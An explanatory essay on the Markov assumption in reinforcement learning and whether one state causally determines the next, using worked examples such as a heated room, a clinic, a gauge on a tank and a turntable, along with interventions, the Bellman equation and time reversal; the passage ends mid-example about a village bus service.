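# Does one state cause the next? Causal structure and the Markov assumption in reinforcement learning

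## The question and the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to act by trial and error. An agent (a game-playing program, a robot, a heating controller) takes an action, the environment changes, the agent receives a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most of the theory assumes that the environment has a state, a summary of how things stand at one moment, and that the next state depends only on the present state and the action the agent takes in it. This is the Markov assumption, named after the mathematician Andrey Markov. It is not clear whether the assumption is a claim about causes, namely that the present state and the action together bring about the next state, although it sounds like one.

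A small disagreement on the forum LessWrong concerns whether the arrows in a diagram of reinforcement learning represent causation. A series of posts there, which includes *Reinforcement, Preference and Utility*, introduces the subject in a deliberately unusual way, by splitting everything into an agent with a memory, M, and the rest of the world, W. The opening post draws arrows from W and M at one time step to W and M at the next, before adding the assumption that the two take turns to change. The post says that such diagrams represent statistical independence, although they look as if they represent causation. If someone knows the world and the memory one step ago, knowing the step before that tells them nothing more about the present. The most informative feature of the diagram is therefore that it has no arrow from two steps back. In the comments, a reader who could not fit the arrows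 to a game of chess asked whether the arrow from one world state to the next meant something other than "causes". The reply was that all the arrows mean the same thing, roughly "causes".

Both answers are defensible. If the arrows are about independence, the diagram is a compact record of which facts help predict which others, and someone could check it just by watching the system. If the arrows mean "causes", the diagram also implies what would happen if someone intervened to change the world at one step. That is a stronger claim, and a diagram can be right about independence but wrong about causes. An example about a trip to the doctor will show how, after the vocabulary of reinforcement learning is introduced.

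### States, actions and the transition kernel

In a room with a heater, the state at the start of each hour is either warm or cold, and the agent's action is to switch the heater on or off for that hour. In an account of Q-learning, a learning method that Watkins introduced in 1989, Humphrys describes an agent that, at each step, observes a state x, takes an action a, observes a new state y and receives an immediate reward r. The new state and the reward are random, but their probability distributions are fixed for each pair of state and action. The heated room has four such pairs, so four entries, with numbers invented for this example, cover all the possible changes of state.

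| Room now | Heater | Probability that the room is warm an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| cold | off | 0.1 |
| cold | on | 0.8 |
| warm | off | 0.8 |
| warm | on | 1.0 |

This table is a transition kernel, the function P(s' | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s' for every state s and action a. "Fixed" means that the table's four numbers are the same in every hour.

The reward might be 1 for each hour that starts warm, minus 0.3 if the heater runs. Definitions of the reward differ slightly, but the difference doesn't affect the question of causation. *Reinforcement, Preference and Utility* defines the reward as a function of the present state and action, and the agent's total score as the sum of rewards over all steps. The textbook section *Reinforcement Learning* also lets the reward depend on the next state.

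A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards and a kernel that does not depend on earlier history. Boutilier (2014), in *CSC2534 Lecture7*, writes it as M = (S, A, P, R) and assumes that the learner knows the possible states and actions but not the kernel P or the reward function R. The simplest remedy in those lectures is to act for a while, record what happens, estimate P and R from the observed frequencies, and then solve the estimated model as though it were the true one. This procedure can be described without the word "cause". For example, if an agent has switched the heater on in a cold room 50 times and found the room warm an hour later 40 times, it estimates the probability of that transition as 0.8.

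A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions from what it has observed or remembers. For example, "heater on when cold, off when warm" is a policy that uses only the present temperature. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) treat a policy as a sequence of decision rules that can use the whole history of what the agent has perceived and done.

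The agent may also perceive only part of the state. An observation is what the agent receives at a time step. A thermometer reading, for instance, leaves out the open window. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, write the state as a pair, S_t = (O_t, Z_t), where O_t is the part the agent observes and Z_t is the part it does not. The LessWrong series makes a similar distinction and adds that a designer can choose the policy and how the agent updates its memory, while the laws of nature fix how the world responds to an action and what the sensors pick up.

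### Independence and screening off

Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are ill on Monday morning. During the week, 60 of them see a doctor, and so do 45 of the 900 healthy people, for reasons such as check-ups. Of the 105 people who saw a doctor, 60 (57%) were ill on Monday, compared with 40 (4.5%) of the 895 who did not. Two variables are independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, so illness and doctor visits are not independent here.

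A third variable is whether a person has a ticket from the clinic's car park. Four in five visitors, ill or healthy, drive to the clinic and come home with a ticket, and nobody else has one. So 48 of the 100 ill people have a ticket (48%), compared with 36 of the 900 healthy people (4%), which makes illness a good predictor of having a ticket. But among people who visited, 80% have a ticket whether or not they are ill, and among those who did not visit, nobody has one. Once we know whether someone visited, knowing whether they are ill doesn't help us predict whether they have a ticket. In symbols, P(ticket | visit, illness) = P(ticket | visit). This is conditional independence, and philosophers say that the visit screens off the ticket from the illness. In general, X screens off Y from Z when Y and Z are independent once X is known.

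In this case the screening off runs along a chain of causes, from illness to visit to ticket. It can also occur between two effects of a common cause. Suppose illness also keeps people away from work, and the visit and the absence have no other common cause. Then illness screens off the visit from the absence, though neither causes the other. Screening off is a fact about probabilities, and more than one causal structure can produce it. The Markov assumption is a claim of this type, that the present state and action screen off the next state from the past.

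### Seeing and doing

A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. The direct causes of a variable are its parents in the graph. To get probabilities out of such a graph, Schulte and Poupart give each variable a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values and multiply the tables together:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

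Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. With a single arrow from illness to visit, the probability that a person is ill and sees the doctor is P(ill) × P(visit | ill) = 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which is the 60 people in 1,000.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. In the formula, this means deleting the factor for X, fixing X at x, and leaving every other factor unchanged. Schulte and Poupart show why this matters with the example of doctor's visits, which are correlated with illness even though making somebody visit the doctor does not make them ill. In the town above, P(ill | visit) is 0.57. If the mayor orders everybody to the clinic, the factor P(visit | ill) is deleted and P(ill) remains, so P(ill | do(visit)) is 0.10. (Illness means illness on Monday morning, so a cure on Wednesday does not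 affect it.) Closing the clinic would also leave 10% of the town ill, rather than the 4.5% observed among people who stay away.

We can also draw the arrow from visit to illness, with P(visit) = 0.105, P(ill | visit) = 0.57 and P(ill | no visit) = 0.045. Multiplying these gives every combination of illness and visit the same probability as before, apart from rounding, so no amount of records from the town could distinguish the two graphs. But if we delete the factor for the visit, the reversed graph gives P(ill | do(visit)) = 0.57, which would mean that the mayor's order makes more than half the town ill. The reversed graph is therefore absurd as a causal graph, even though it summarizes the statistical dependence correctly. The LessWrong post warns about this gap, and the reply in the comments overlooks it.

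A structural causal model replaces the tables in a causal graph with equations. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes and a noise term. Suppose illness affects whether a person goes to the doctor, and let U, a random number between 0 and 1, stand for everything else that affects it. An ill person goes if U is below 0.6, and a healthy person goes if U is below 0.05. The intervention do(visit) replaces the equation for visiting with "the person goes" and leaves the equation for illness unchanged.

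Bareinboim and colleagues base reinforcement learning on models of this kind. In their account, any environment decomposes into autonomous mechanisms, and every standard setting in the field already encodes a structural causal model, stated or not. They distinguish seeing, P(y | x), from doing, P(y | do(x)), and both from imagining what would have happened had one acted differently. A driver who asks whether braking hard will avoid an accident is asking about doing. Yet they describe an MDP in statistical terms, as a setting where a finite set of state variables is sufficient to summarise the history. Both descriptions are common in the field, but getting from the statistical one to the causal one requires an argument. Rewriting the kernel as an equation is not enough. One can say that the room is warm next hour if U falls below the entry in the table, but one can also write such an equation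 for the reversed graph of the clinic without making that graph any more causal.

### The arrow in dispute

Leaving out the reward, the standard graph of an MDP has three arrows for each time step. One runs from the state to the action, S_t → A_t, because the agent looks at the state before it acts. The other two run to the next state, one from the action, A_t → S_{t+1}, and one from the current state, S_t → S_{t+1}. The policy gives the probabilities for the action, and the kernel gives those for the next state. The same pattern repeats from S_{t+1}.

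Few people dispute the arrows into and out of the action. The designer made the action depend on the state, and the agent tests the effect of its actions every time it flips the switch and waits, provided nothing hidden influences both the switch and the room. The dispute is about the arrow from state to state. An agent chooses its actions, but it mostly observes its states rather than setting them. In the record of 50 cold hours with the heater on, the room was already cold for whatever reason, and nobody had made it cold to see what would follow.

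Schulte and Poupart rely on the principle that effects do not come before their causes, so a later state or reward cannot cause an earlier state or action. This rules out backward causal arrows but does not establish forward ones. For example, an ill person may see a doctor on Tuesday and miss work on Wednesday because of the illness, not because of the visit.

The expression do(S_t = s) has a formal meaning even though the agent in reinforcement learning can intervene only through its actions. Schulte and Poupart note that the do-operation is well defined for every variable in a causal model, not only for the one that represents the agent's decision. In their model of a player in a game such as hockey, one can ask for the effect of taking a shot, but also of moving the player away from the goal or injuring the player. In the heated room, do(S_t = warm) might represent a neighbour warming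 the room with a hot-air blower. It is harder to say whether something outside the agent could always set any variable that a modeller might put into a state.

Suppose the graph is causal after all. "The state causes the next state" can still mean two things, because there are two routes from S_t to S_{t+1}, the direct arrow and the detour through the action. To isolate the direct route, fix the action and compare the entries P(s' | s, a) for different states s. With the heater held off, making the room warm instead of cold raises the chance of a warm room an hour later from 0.1 to 0.8, a large direct effect. To count both routes, let the agent respond, and average the kernel over the policy π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s:

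P(s' | do(S_t = s)) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s' | s, a)

Under a policy that turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, a cold room has a 0.8 probability of being warm an hour later. A warm room has the same probability of being warm an hour later. Setting the current state therefore does not change the probability that the room is warm an hour later, because the state's effect through the heater exactly cancels its direct effect.

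The reverse happens in a lift where pressing a button always brings it to the chosen floor by the next time step, wherever it started. The kernel has the same entries for every starting floor, and there is no direct arrow from one state to the next. If the passenger presses 5 on the ground floor and 0 everywhere else, moving the lift to another floor beforehand can still change where it ends up, but only by changing which button the passenger presses.

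## What the Markov property says

The simplest Markov process has no agent in it. A sequence of random variables X_0, X_1, X_2, … is a Markov chain if, at every step t,

P(X_{t+1} | X_t, X_{t−1}, …, X_0) = P(X_{t+1} | X_t)

If the heater in the room breaks and stays off, the temperature becomes a chain of this kind. A cold room then has a 0.1 probability of being warm an hour later, whether it has been cold for an hour or a week. The equation can also hold when the present state doesn't help predict the next one, as in a series of fair coin flips, where each flip is independent of the one before.

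With an agent, the record becomes S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, and so on, where R_{t+1} is the reward that follows action A_t. The Markov property is then

P(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} | S_t, A_t, all earlier history) = P(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} | S_t, A_t)

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, write the probabilities on the right as a single function, p(s', r | s, a). Summing it over all possible rewards gives the transition kernel P(s' | s, a).

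The reward has to satisfy the equation too. For example, a café might give away every tenth coffee. If the state records only whether the customer is in the café, the property fails, because the reward depends on how many coffees the customer bought earlier. The property holds if the state also includes the number of stamps on the customer's loyalty card.

Whether the equation holds can also depend on how the agent behaves. Suppose a robot faces a locked door and sees only whether the door is open or closed. It can turn the key, which unlocks the door for good, or pull the handle. If it only pulls, the door stays closed and the sequence of observations is trivially Markov. If it picks its actions at random, a pull opens the closed door only if the robot turned the key earlier, so the next observation depends on the history as well as on the current observation and action.

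Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*, therefore separates a property of the sequence from a property of the environment. An observation gives a Markov state only if the equation holds for every way of choosing actions that uses only past information. "Open or closed" fails this test. Szepesvári calls these ways of choosing actions "causal", meaning only that the agent does not use the future or the environment's hidden variables; the term does not refer to interventions. His definition uses the same function p at every time step, so it also assumes that the dynamics never change.

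### The same process under different descriptions

Szepesvári notes that to prove the Markov property fails, it is enough to find two histories that agree on the present state and action but give different probabilities for what comes next. A ball rolling without friction along a straight track at one metre per second has two such histories if the state is only its position. When the ball is at 5 m, it will be at 6 m a second later if it was at 4 m a second earlier, but at 4 m if it was at 6 m.

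If the state includes both position and velocity, it has the Markov property. A ball at 5 m with velocity +1 will next be at 6 m with velocity +1, wherever it was before. Adding velocity to the state doesn't change how the ball moves, which is why Sutton and Barto call the property "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". The state must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

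One can also keep position alone and allow a longer memory. A process has order k if the last k values screen off the next one from everything earlier:

P(X_{t+1} | X_t, …, X_0) = P(X_{t+1} | X_t, …, X_{t−k+1})

A Markov chain has order 1. The ball's position has order 2 because the last two positions determine the velocity, so the next position is X_t + (X_t − X_{t−1}).

For example, a nurse works tomorrow night with probability 0.9 if she worked neither tonight nor last night, 0.5 if she worked one of the two, and 0.1 if she worked both. If we know only that she worked tonight, we cannot tell whether the probability for tomorrow is 0.5 or 0.1, so her rota has order 2.

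Stacking turns any process of order k into one of order 1. Define a new state that contains the last k values:

Z_t = (X_t, X_{t−1}, …, X_{t−k+1})

The next stack is Z_{t+1} = (X_{t+1}, X_t, …, X_{t−k+2}). Every entry except X_{t+1} is already in Z_t, and the probabilities for X_{t+1} depend only on the k values in Z_t. So Z_t screens off Z_{t+1} from all earlier stacks. The nurse's rota has four possible stacks. If the nurse is on tonight and was off last night, the stack is (on, off), and the next stack is (on, on) or (off, on), each with probability 0.5. If an agent's actions have delayed effects, the stack must also include the recent actions.

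Xu, Maasch and Gan (2026), in *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States*, use the same construction but count the order differently. Their state of order W contains the present observation and the W before it, so an ordinary MDP has order 0. They also point out that the number of possible states grows rapidly with the length of the stack. With ten possible observations, a stack of four has 10,000 possible values, and an agent that learns a separate entry for each one needs a lot of experience.

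A finite stack isn't always enough. Suppose a sensor measures the ball's position with a random error, and nobody knows the ball's speed in advance. Two readings give a rough estimate of the velocity and ten give a better one, so older readings never become useless. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, studies errors that each carry over a fraction of the previous error. The readings are then not Markov, but the true state together with the current error is. This helps little if the agent cannot observe the error, as is usual with hidden variables.

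The complete history is always a Markov state. If the state at time t lists everything the agent has observed, done and received up to t, it leaves out nothing earlier, so the equation holds automatically. But in one continuous run, each history is longer than the one before, so no state ever recurs. The agent then has no repeated states to learn from, whereas with "cold" as a state it could estimate the effect of the heater from 50 cold hours. Starting afresh every day would hardly help, because after 24 hours with two temperatures and two switch settings, there are 2⁴⁹ possible histories, about 560 trillion.

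Every process has some Markov state, so saying that a process has one tells us nothing about it. It is informative to say that a particular short list of variables is Markov, because that claim can be false.

### Where the Bellman equation uses the property

Most methods of reinforcement learning estimate how much reward the agent can expect from each state. Let γ, the discount rate, be a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The return from time t onwards is

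G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + … = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}

The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected return from that state, v(s) = E[G_t | S_t = s]. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. To derive it, replace G_t by R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1} and average over the action, the next state and the reward:

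v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ_{s',r} p(s', r | s, a) × ( r + γ E[G_{t+1} | S_t = s, A_t = a, R_{t+1} = r, S_{t+1} = s'] )

So far this is only the arithmetic of averages. The expectation at the end still depends on the old state, the old action and the reward. The Markov property enters at the next step:

E[G_{t+1} | S_t = s, A_t = a, R_{t+1} = r, S_{t+1} = s'] = E[G_{t+1} | S_{t+1} = s'] = v(s')

Given the new state, the earlier record makes no difference to what follows, so we can drop it. (The policy must also look only at the current state, or the old state could affect later actions. For the second equality, the policy and the dynamics must stay the same over time.) The result is the Bellman equation:

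v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ_{s',r} p(s', r | s, a) × ( r + γ v(s') )

Sutton and Barto write the shorter expectation straight away, so a reader of their derivation can easily miss the step.

In the heated room, take γ = 0.9 and the policy "on when cold, off when warm", under which either state leads to a warm room with probability 0.8. With the same rewards as before, the equation gives

v(warm) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 v(warm) + 0.2 v(cold))

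v(cold) = −0.3 + 0.9 × (0.8 v(warm) + 0.2 v(cold))

The solution is v(warm) = 7.66 and v(cold) = 6.36. These two numbers summarise the infinite future, and the agent needs no separate value for a room that has been cold for a long time. For the same reason, as Szepesvári points out, when the Markov property holds, the best way to collect future reward depends only on the latest observation.

The Bellman equation can give wrong values when the state lacks the Markov property. Suppose a ball starts either at 4 m rolling right or at 6 m rolling left, with equal probability, and moves at 1 m/s. The game ends after two seconds, with a reward of 1 if the ball is at 6 m and 0 otherwise. A ball that starts at 4 m always ends at 6 m, so without discounting the value of that start is 1. The ball is at 5 m after one second wherever it started, and half the time it goes on to 6 m, so the value of 5 m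 is 0.5. A Bellman equation with position as the state would set the value of starting at 4 m equal to the value of 5 m, which is 0.5. This is wrong because the starting position tells us which way the ball is rolling, and the equation's derivation discards that information.

### Three claims with one name

Two other uses of "Markov", both about causal models, are easy to confuse with the property above. The causal Markov condition applies to a causal graph rather than a sequence, and requires each variable to be independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, calls a structural causal model Markovian if its graph has no cycles and its noise terms are all independent of one another.

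A Markovian model in Pearl's sense always satisfies the causal Markov condition, which implies the Markov property if the graph has the right shape. In the standard graph of an MDP, the direct causes of S_{t+1} are S_t and A_t, and nothing earlier is an effect of S_{t+1}. The next state is therefore independent of the earlier history given S_t and A_t. The same argument works for the reward if its direct causes are also S_t and A_t.

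In the graph of the nurse's rota, each night's work has two direct causes, the two nights before it. Given those, earlier nights make no difference, so the causal Markov condition holds. If those two nights and an independent random number together determine each night's work, the model is also Markovian in Pearl's sense. But the sequence of nights is not a Markov chain, because one night is not enough to predict the next.

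The sequence can also be Markov while the causal condition fails. For example, suppose one hidden switch controls two lamps, and a coin flip sets the switch every hour. The state of the two lamps is a Markov chain, since their state each hour is independent of their earlier states. Neither lamp affects the other, so a causal graph of the lamps alone has no arrows. The causal Markov condition then implies that the lamps are independent within each hour, but they always match. The condition fails because the graph omits their common cause.

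The causal Markov condition can hold without independent noise. Suppose icy roads make a bus late, and cold nights both ice the roads and make the engine hard to start. If we record only ice and lateness, the graph has one arrow, from ice to lateness. The condition holds trivially because there is no third variable in the graph that lateness must be independent of, given ice. But the cold contributes to the noise in both equations, so the noise terms are dependent, and salting the road would reduce lateness less than we would predict from the bus company's records.

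Xu and colleagues make a weaker assumption than independent noise, because noise in applications such as healthcare often has seasonal trends. They assume only that, given a variable's direct causes, its noise is independent of the noise in its non-effects. They prove that this implies the causal Markov condition.

### Reading the record backwards

Causes come before their effects, but the Markov property has no direction in time. If the future is independent of the past given the present, then the past is also independent of the future given the present, because conditional independence is symmetric.

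Take an agent with a fixed policy that looks only at the current state. Its states form a Markov chain, whose transition probabilities P(s' | s) are the kernel averaged over the policy. (If the policy used memory, earlier states could influence the next one through the action, and the states alone might not form a chain.) Now read the record from the end to the beginning. Is the state before x still independent of everything after x? Virtamo, in *Queueing Theory / Time reversal*, gives a short proof for a chain whose long-run probabilities have settled down, and the central step works for other chains as well. Writing "later" for the states after time t+1, the definition of conditional probability gives

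P(S_t = y | S_{t+1} = x, later) = [ P(S_t = y, S_{t+1} = x) × P(later | S_t = y, S_{t+1} = x) ] / [ P(S_{t+1} = x) × P(later | S_{t+1} = x) ]

By the Markov property, S_t makes no difference to the later states once we know S_{t+1}. The two factors for "later" are therefore equal, and they cancel. This leaves

P(S_t = y | S_{t+1} = x, later) = P(S_t = y) × P(x | y) / P(S_{t+1} = x)

The later states have dropped out, so the reversed sequence is Markov too.

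For example, suppose an agent pushes a turntable with three positions, A, B and C, at every step. Each push moves the turntable on by one position (A to B, B to C, C to A) with probability 0.9, and slips with probability 0.1, leaving the turntable where it was. In the long run, the turntable spends a third of the steps in each position. If it is now at B, the probability that it was at A one step ago is (1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3) = 0.9, and the probability that it was already at B is 0.1. A film of the turntable played backwards therefore also shows a Markov chain, which goes from B to A, A to C and C to B, each with probability 0.9.

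Knowing only that the process is Markov isn't enough to tell which film is the original, because the process is Markov in both directions. Somebody who also knows which way the turntable turns can easily tell. Random's *Time Reversal in Discrete-Time Chains*, part of an online probability course, gives the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's test for whether the two directions differ statistically. A chain that has settled into its long-run probabilities looks the same in both directions only if, for every loop of states, the product of the transition probabilities is the same both ways round. For the turntable, the product is 0.9³ = 0.729 in one direction and 0 in the other, so the two directions do differ.

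Once a two-state chain that can move both ways has settled into its long-run distribution, its statistics are the same forwards and backwards in time. The statistics of the room with the broken heater therefore don't show which way time runs. The room is cold two thirds of the time. If it is cold now, the probability that it was warm an hour ago is (1/3 × 0.2) / (2/3) = 0.1, which is also the probability that it will be warm an hour from now.

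If the arrow from one state to the next represented only the Markov property, we could just as well draw it from the later state to the earlier one. One difference between the directions is that the forward probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 at every step, while the backward ones change from step to step until the process settles down. Suppose the turntable starts at A. If it is at B after one step, it must have come from A. If it is at B after two steps, it is equally likely to have come from A or to have stayed at B. The difference between the directions comes from assuming a constant kernel, which the Markov property does not require.

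## Whether one state causes the next

The Markov property holds just as well for a record read backwards, so it can't show that one state causes the next. A causal test needs an intervention. Suppose someone outside the process sets the current state to s, sets the agent's action to a, and watches what follows. The current state directly causes the next one if

P(S_{t+1} | do(S_t = s), do(A_t = a))

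varies with s for at least one action a.

The graph needs an arrow from one state to the next if the current state directly affects the next one under even a single action. In the lift from the first section, every button brings the lift to the chosen floor, so the floor it starts from has no direct effect. But if the passenger can also press nothing, and the lift then stays put, moving it from the second floor to the fourth changes where it is at the next step.

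The total effect also includes the path through the agent's response, because the agent still chooses the action. The earlier calculations of both effects in the heated room treated the entries of the kernel P(s' | s, a) as probabilities after an intervention, and this needs justification.

### The case for "yes"

A short argument seems to show that one state causes the next. A kernel gives the probabilities of the next state for every state and action. Earlier history makes no difference, so these probabilities hold however the process reached its current state. If someone sets the state to s and the action to a, the next state must therefore have the probabilities P(s' | s, a). The current state then causes the next one whenever two states have different next-state probabilities for the same action, as warm and cold do in the heated room.

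Some authors build this conclusion into their model. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) writes an MDP as a structural causal model with the equation S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t), where U_t is noise. In that model, setting the state and the action makes the kernel the exact distribution of the next state. *Structural Causal Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Luczkow, 2020) proves that every MDP has such a representation. But its definition only requires a representation to reproduce the MDP's conditional probabilities, and the clinic's reversed graph did the same for the town.

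Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, treats the causal step as a separate assumption. Nayebi asks what an observer could learn about an environment from the choices of an agent that performs well in it. The agent must bet on transitions. Before n trials of action a in state s, it commits to reaching s' either at most k times or more than k times. An observer can estimate P(s' | s, a) by offering this bet for every k from 0 to n and noting which side the agent takes. The estimate improves as n grows and as the agent makes fewer bad bets. To read the estimate causally, Nayebi assumes that P(s' | s, a) and P(s' | s, do(a)) differ by at most ε, and adds ε to the possible error. The bets do not test this assumption, which covers only interventions on the action. The argument above needs a similar assumption about the state.

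The assumption about the state is true if the record contains everything that directly causes the state. Schulte and Poupart prove that once we know all the direct causes of a variable, setting the variable and merely seeing it take the same value give the same probabilities for other variables. Suppose that, apart from independent noise, the only direct causes of S_t are S_{t−1} and A_{t−1}, and that the agent chooses A_t by looking only at S_t. Then

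P(S_{t+1} | S_{t−1}, A_{t−1}, do(S_t = s), do(A_t = a))

= P(S_{t+1} | S_{t−1}, A_{t−1}, S_t = s, A_t = a)

= P(S_{t+1} | S_t = s, A_t = a)

The first equality applies their result to the state and the action together, and the second is the Markov property. The previous state and action do not appear in the last line, so averaging over them changes nothing, and setting the state gives the kernel. This assumes that s could have followed each of those earlier state-action pairs. The result therefore depends on both the Markov property and a claim about what causes the current state, and that claim can be false even when the Markov property is true.

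### A gauge that predicts but does not cause

Suppose the water level in a tank starts high or low with equal chance, and each hour it stays the same with probability 0.9. A gauge shows the level exactly, and the record contains only the gauge's readings. The readings form a Markov chain, since the next reading is high with probability 0.9 after a high reading and 0.1 after a low one, regardless of earlier readings.

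Now someone who has not looked at the tank holds the needle at "high" for one reading and then lets go. The tank is still as likely to be high as low, so the probability that the next reading is high is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Holding the needle at "low" also gives 0.5, so one reading does not cause the next. The figures differ in the record, 0.9 against 0.1, even without a causal effect.

The argument for "yes" wrongly assumes that the probabilities hold however the gauge came to read "high". Normally the gauge reads "high" because the tank is full, and holding the needle breaks that connection. The result from Schulte and Poupart doesn't help, because the water level, which directly causes the reading, is missing from the record.

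A forced reading doesn't even screen off the past, so the readings have the Markov property only as long as nobody interferes with them. If the reading an hour before the intervention was high, the reading an hour after it is high with probability 0.82, which is the chance that the level is the same after two hours. If the earlier reading was low, the probability is 0.18.

If the state includes both the water level and the reading, the problem is different. Without interference, the record contains only two of the four possible pairs, (high, high) and (low, low). Holding the needle at "high" over a low tank creates the pair (low, high), which has never occurred, so an agent can't estimate the kernel's entry for it from the record. Someone who knows how the gauge works can still fill in the entry. The next reading is high with probability 0.1, as it is for a low tank when nobody holds the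 needle.

Computer games have the same structure. A game calculates each image from variables in its memory, so painting over a monster on the screen does not remove it from the next image. The current image may still predict the next one well.

The painted screen could affect the game if a player saw it and reacted, and the gauge could affect the tank in the same way. Suppose an agent opens a drain whenever the gauge reads high, and an open drain always leaves the tank low an hour later. At the first reading, the tank is equally likely to be high or low. Holding the needle at "high" for that reading makes the agent open the drain, so the next reading is certain to be low. Holding it at "low" keeps the drain shut, and the next reading is high with probability 0.5, so the forced reading now has a large total effect on the next one.

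The current reading still has no direct effect on the next one. Wherever the needle is, the next reading is low if the drain is held open, and high with probability 50% if the drain is held shut. Someone who relied on the record would also underestimate the danger of tampering. In the record, a low reading with the drain shut is followed by a high one only 10% of the time, because the tank really is low. When the needle is held at "low", half the tanks are full and nobody drains them, so the next reading is high 50% of the time.

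### Independent draws

If someone rolls a fair die at every step, the sequence of numbers is Markov, but no number causes the next. Turning the die to show a six before the roll doesn't change the odds of the next number. Every state has the same row in the transition kernel, so the direct-effect test correctly finds no effect.

Successive states can be independent in the record even when one causes the next. In the heated room, under the policy "on when cold, off when warm", the temperatures look like independent draws, each with a four-in-five chance of being warm, but only because the heater cancels the direct effect of each temperature on the next.

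Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe an assumption that rules out such cases, which they call the Causal Faithfulness Principle. It requires every independence in the probabilities to follow from the shape of the causal graph rather than from numbers that happen to cancel. They justify this partly on the grounds that, in many families of models, an exact cancellation would have probability zero if the numbers were picked at random. Luczkow likewise calls the exceptions fairly pathological.

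This is less convincing when an agent chooses its actions to control the environment. For example, a thermostat's settings are chosen deliberately rather than at random, and a good thermostat makes the temperature an hour from now depend as little as possible on the temperature now. The better it works, the closer the current temperature's direct effect and its effect through the thermostat's actions come to canceling exactly in the recorded data. An agent that sometimes tried the other switch setting would expose the direct effect.

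### Which part of the state does the work

In the LessWrong discussion about arrows, the reader who raised chess reasonably asked why one should draw an arrow from the old position to the new one. A chess player remembers the board, so one could work out the next position from the player's memory and the move alone.

This is correct as a point about prediction. While the player's memory matches the board, memory and move predict the next position exactly as well as board and move do. To tell their effects apart, suppose someone removes a rook from the board while the player is looking away. The player doesn't notice and advances a pawn as planned, so the next position has no rook. If instead the board stays as it is but the player forgets about the rook and advances the same pawn, the rook is still there in the next position. So the board directly causes the next position, while the memory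 affects it only through the choice of move.

A model that wrongly drew the causal arrow from memory to board would have predicted every ordinary game perfectly. Nayebi makes the related point that, in general, the transition function alone does not identify how the components of a state influence one another at the same moment. For example, it might not show whether the water level moves the needle or the needle moves the water.

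We can apply the direct-effect test to each component of a state by setting that component, holding the others and the action fixed, and seeing which components of the next state change. As Luczkow notes, the walls and floors in most video games affect the objects that move around, but nothing affects the walls and floors. A graph with a separate node for each component can leave out the arrows from the moving objects to the walls and floors.

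A single causal graph that covers all situations often has to include almost every arrow. Luczkow's main example is a box of bouncing balls. Any ball can collide with any other, so the graph needs an arrow from every ball to every other. But at most time steps few balls collide, and the next position and velocity of a ball that doesn't collide depend only on its current ones. Luczkow therefore lets the graph depend on the current state and action.

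Luczkow tested the idea with 15 simulated balls and two neural networks. One network predicted which balls were about to influence each other, and the other used those predictions to predict the next state. The first network was never given the true collisions and learned very little, because predicting that nothing will collide is nearly always right. The prediction error on new data was about 645. When Luczkow supplied the true collisions, it fell to 397. He doesn't consider this a big improvement, and explains that in this environment one can predict most of the next state by assuming every ball keeps moving as before. The experiment shows that knowing the causal links at each step helps somewhat, but that they are hard to learn from prediction errors alone.

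### States that cover several situations

A state is usually a summary, and different underlying conditions may fit the same summary. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate the problem with an invented example about cholesterol. Total cholesterol combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
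| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

A doctor can set a patient's total cholesterol to medium in two ways, and the patient's risk depends on which one the doctor uses. The risk is 0.8 if the treatment gives the patient low HDL and high LDL, and 0.1 if it gives the patient high HDL and low LDL. In their example, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, so the risk among people whose total is already medium is 0.61, which is not the risk under either treatment.

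A randomised trial would not solve this. It would give a single risk for the drug the doctors used, and the result would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total could have the opposite effect on risk. According to Spirtes and Scheines, an honest answer would be the whole range of possible effects, or "can't tell".

The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 0.3 for both ways of having medium cholesterol, so it doesn't matter which one the doctor brings about. Even then, the treatment has no definite effect on another disease that depends only on HDL, for which the risk is either 0.2 or 0.9. A summary can be good enough for predicting an intervention's effect on one variable but not on another. In reinforcement learning, a state might therefore be adequate for predicting an action's effect on the reward but not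 on the next state.

The Markov property doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose a village bus service is either running or suspended. On each day that it runs, the depot tosses a fair coin to choose between the new bus and the old one. The service always runs the day after the new bus goes out, but runs with probability 0.6 the day after the old bus does. After a suspended day, it runs with probability 0.5. Each toss is independent, so earlier days don't help predict which bus is out today, and the sequence of "running" and "suspended" is Markov. After a running day, the service runs again with probability 0.8.

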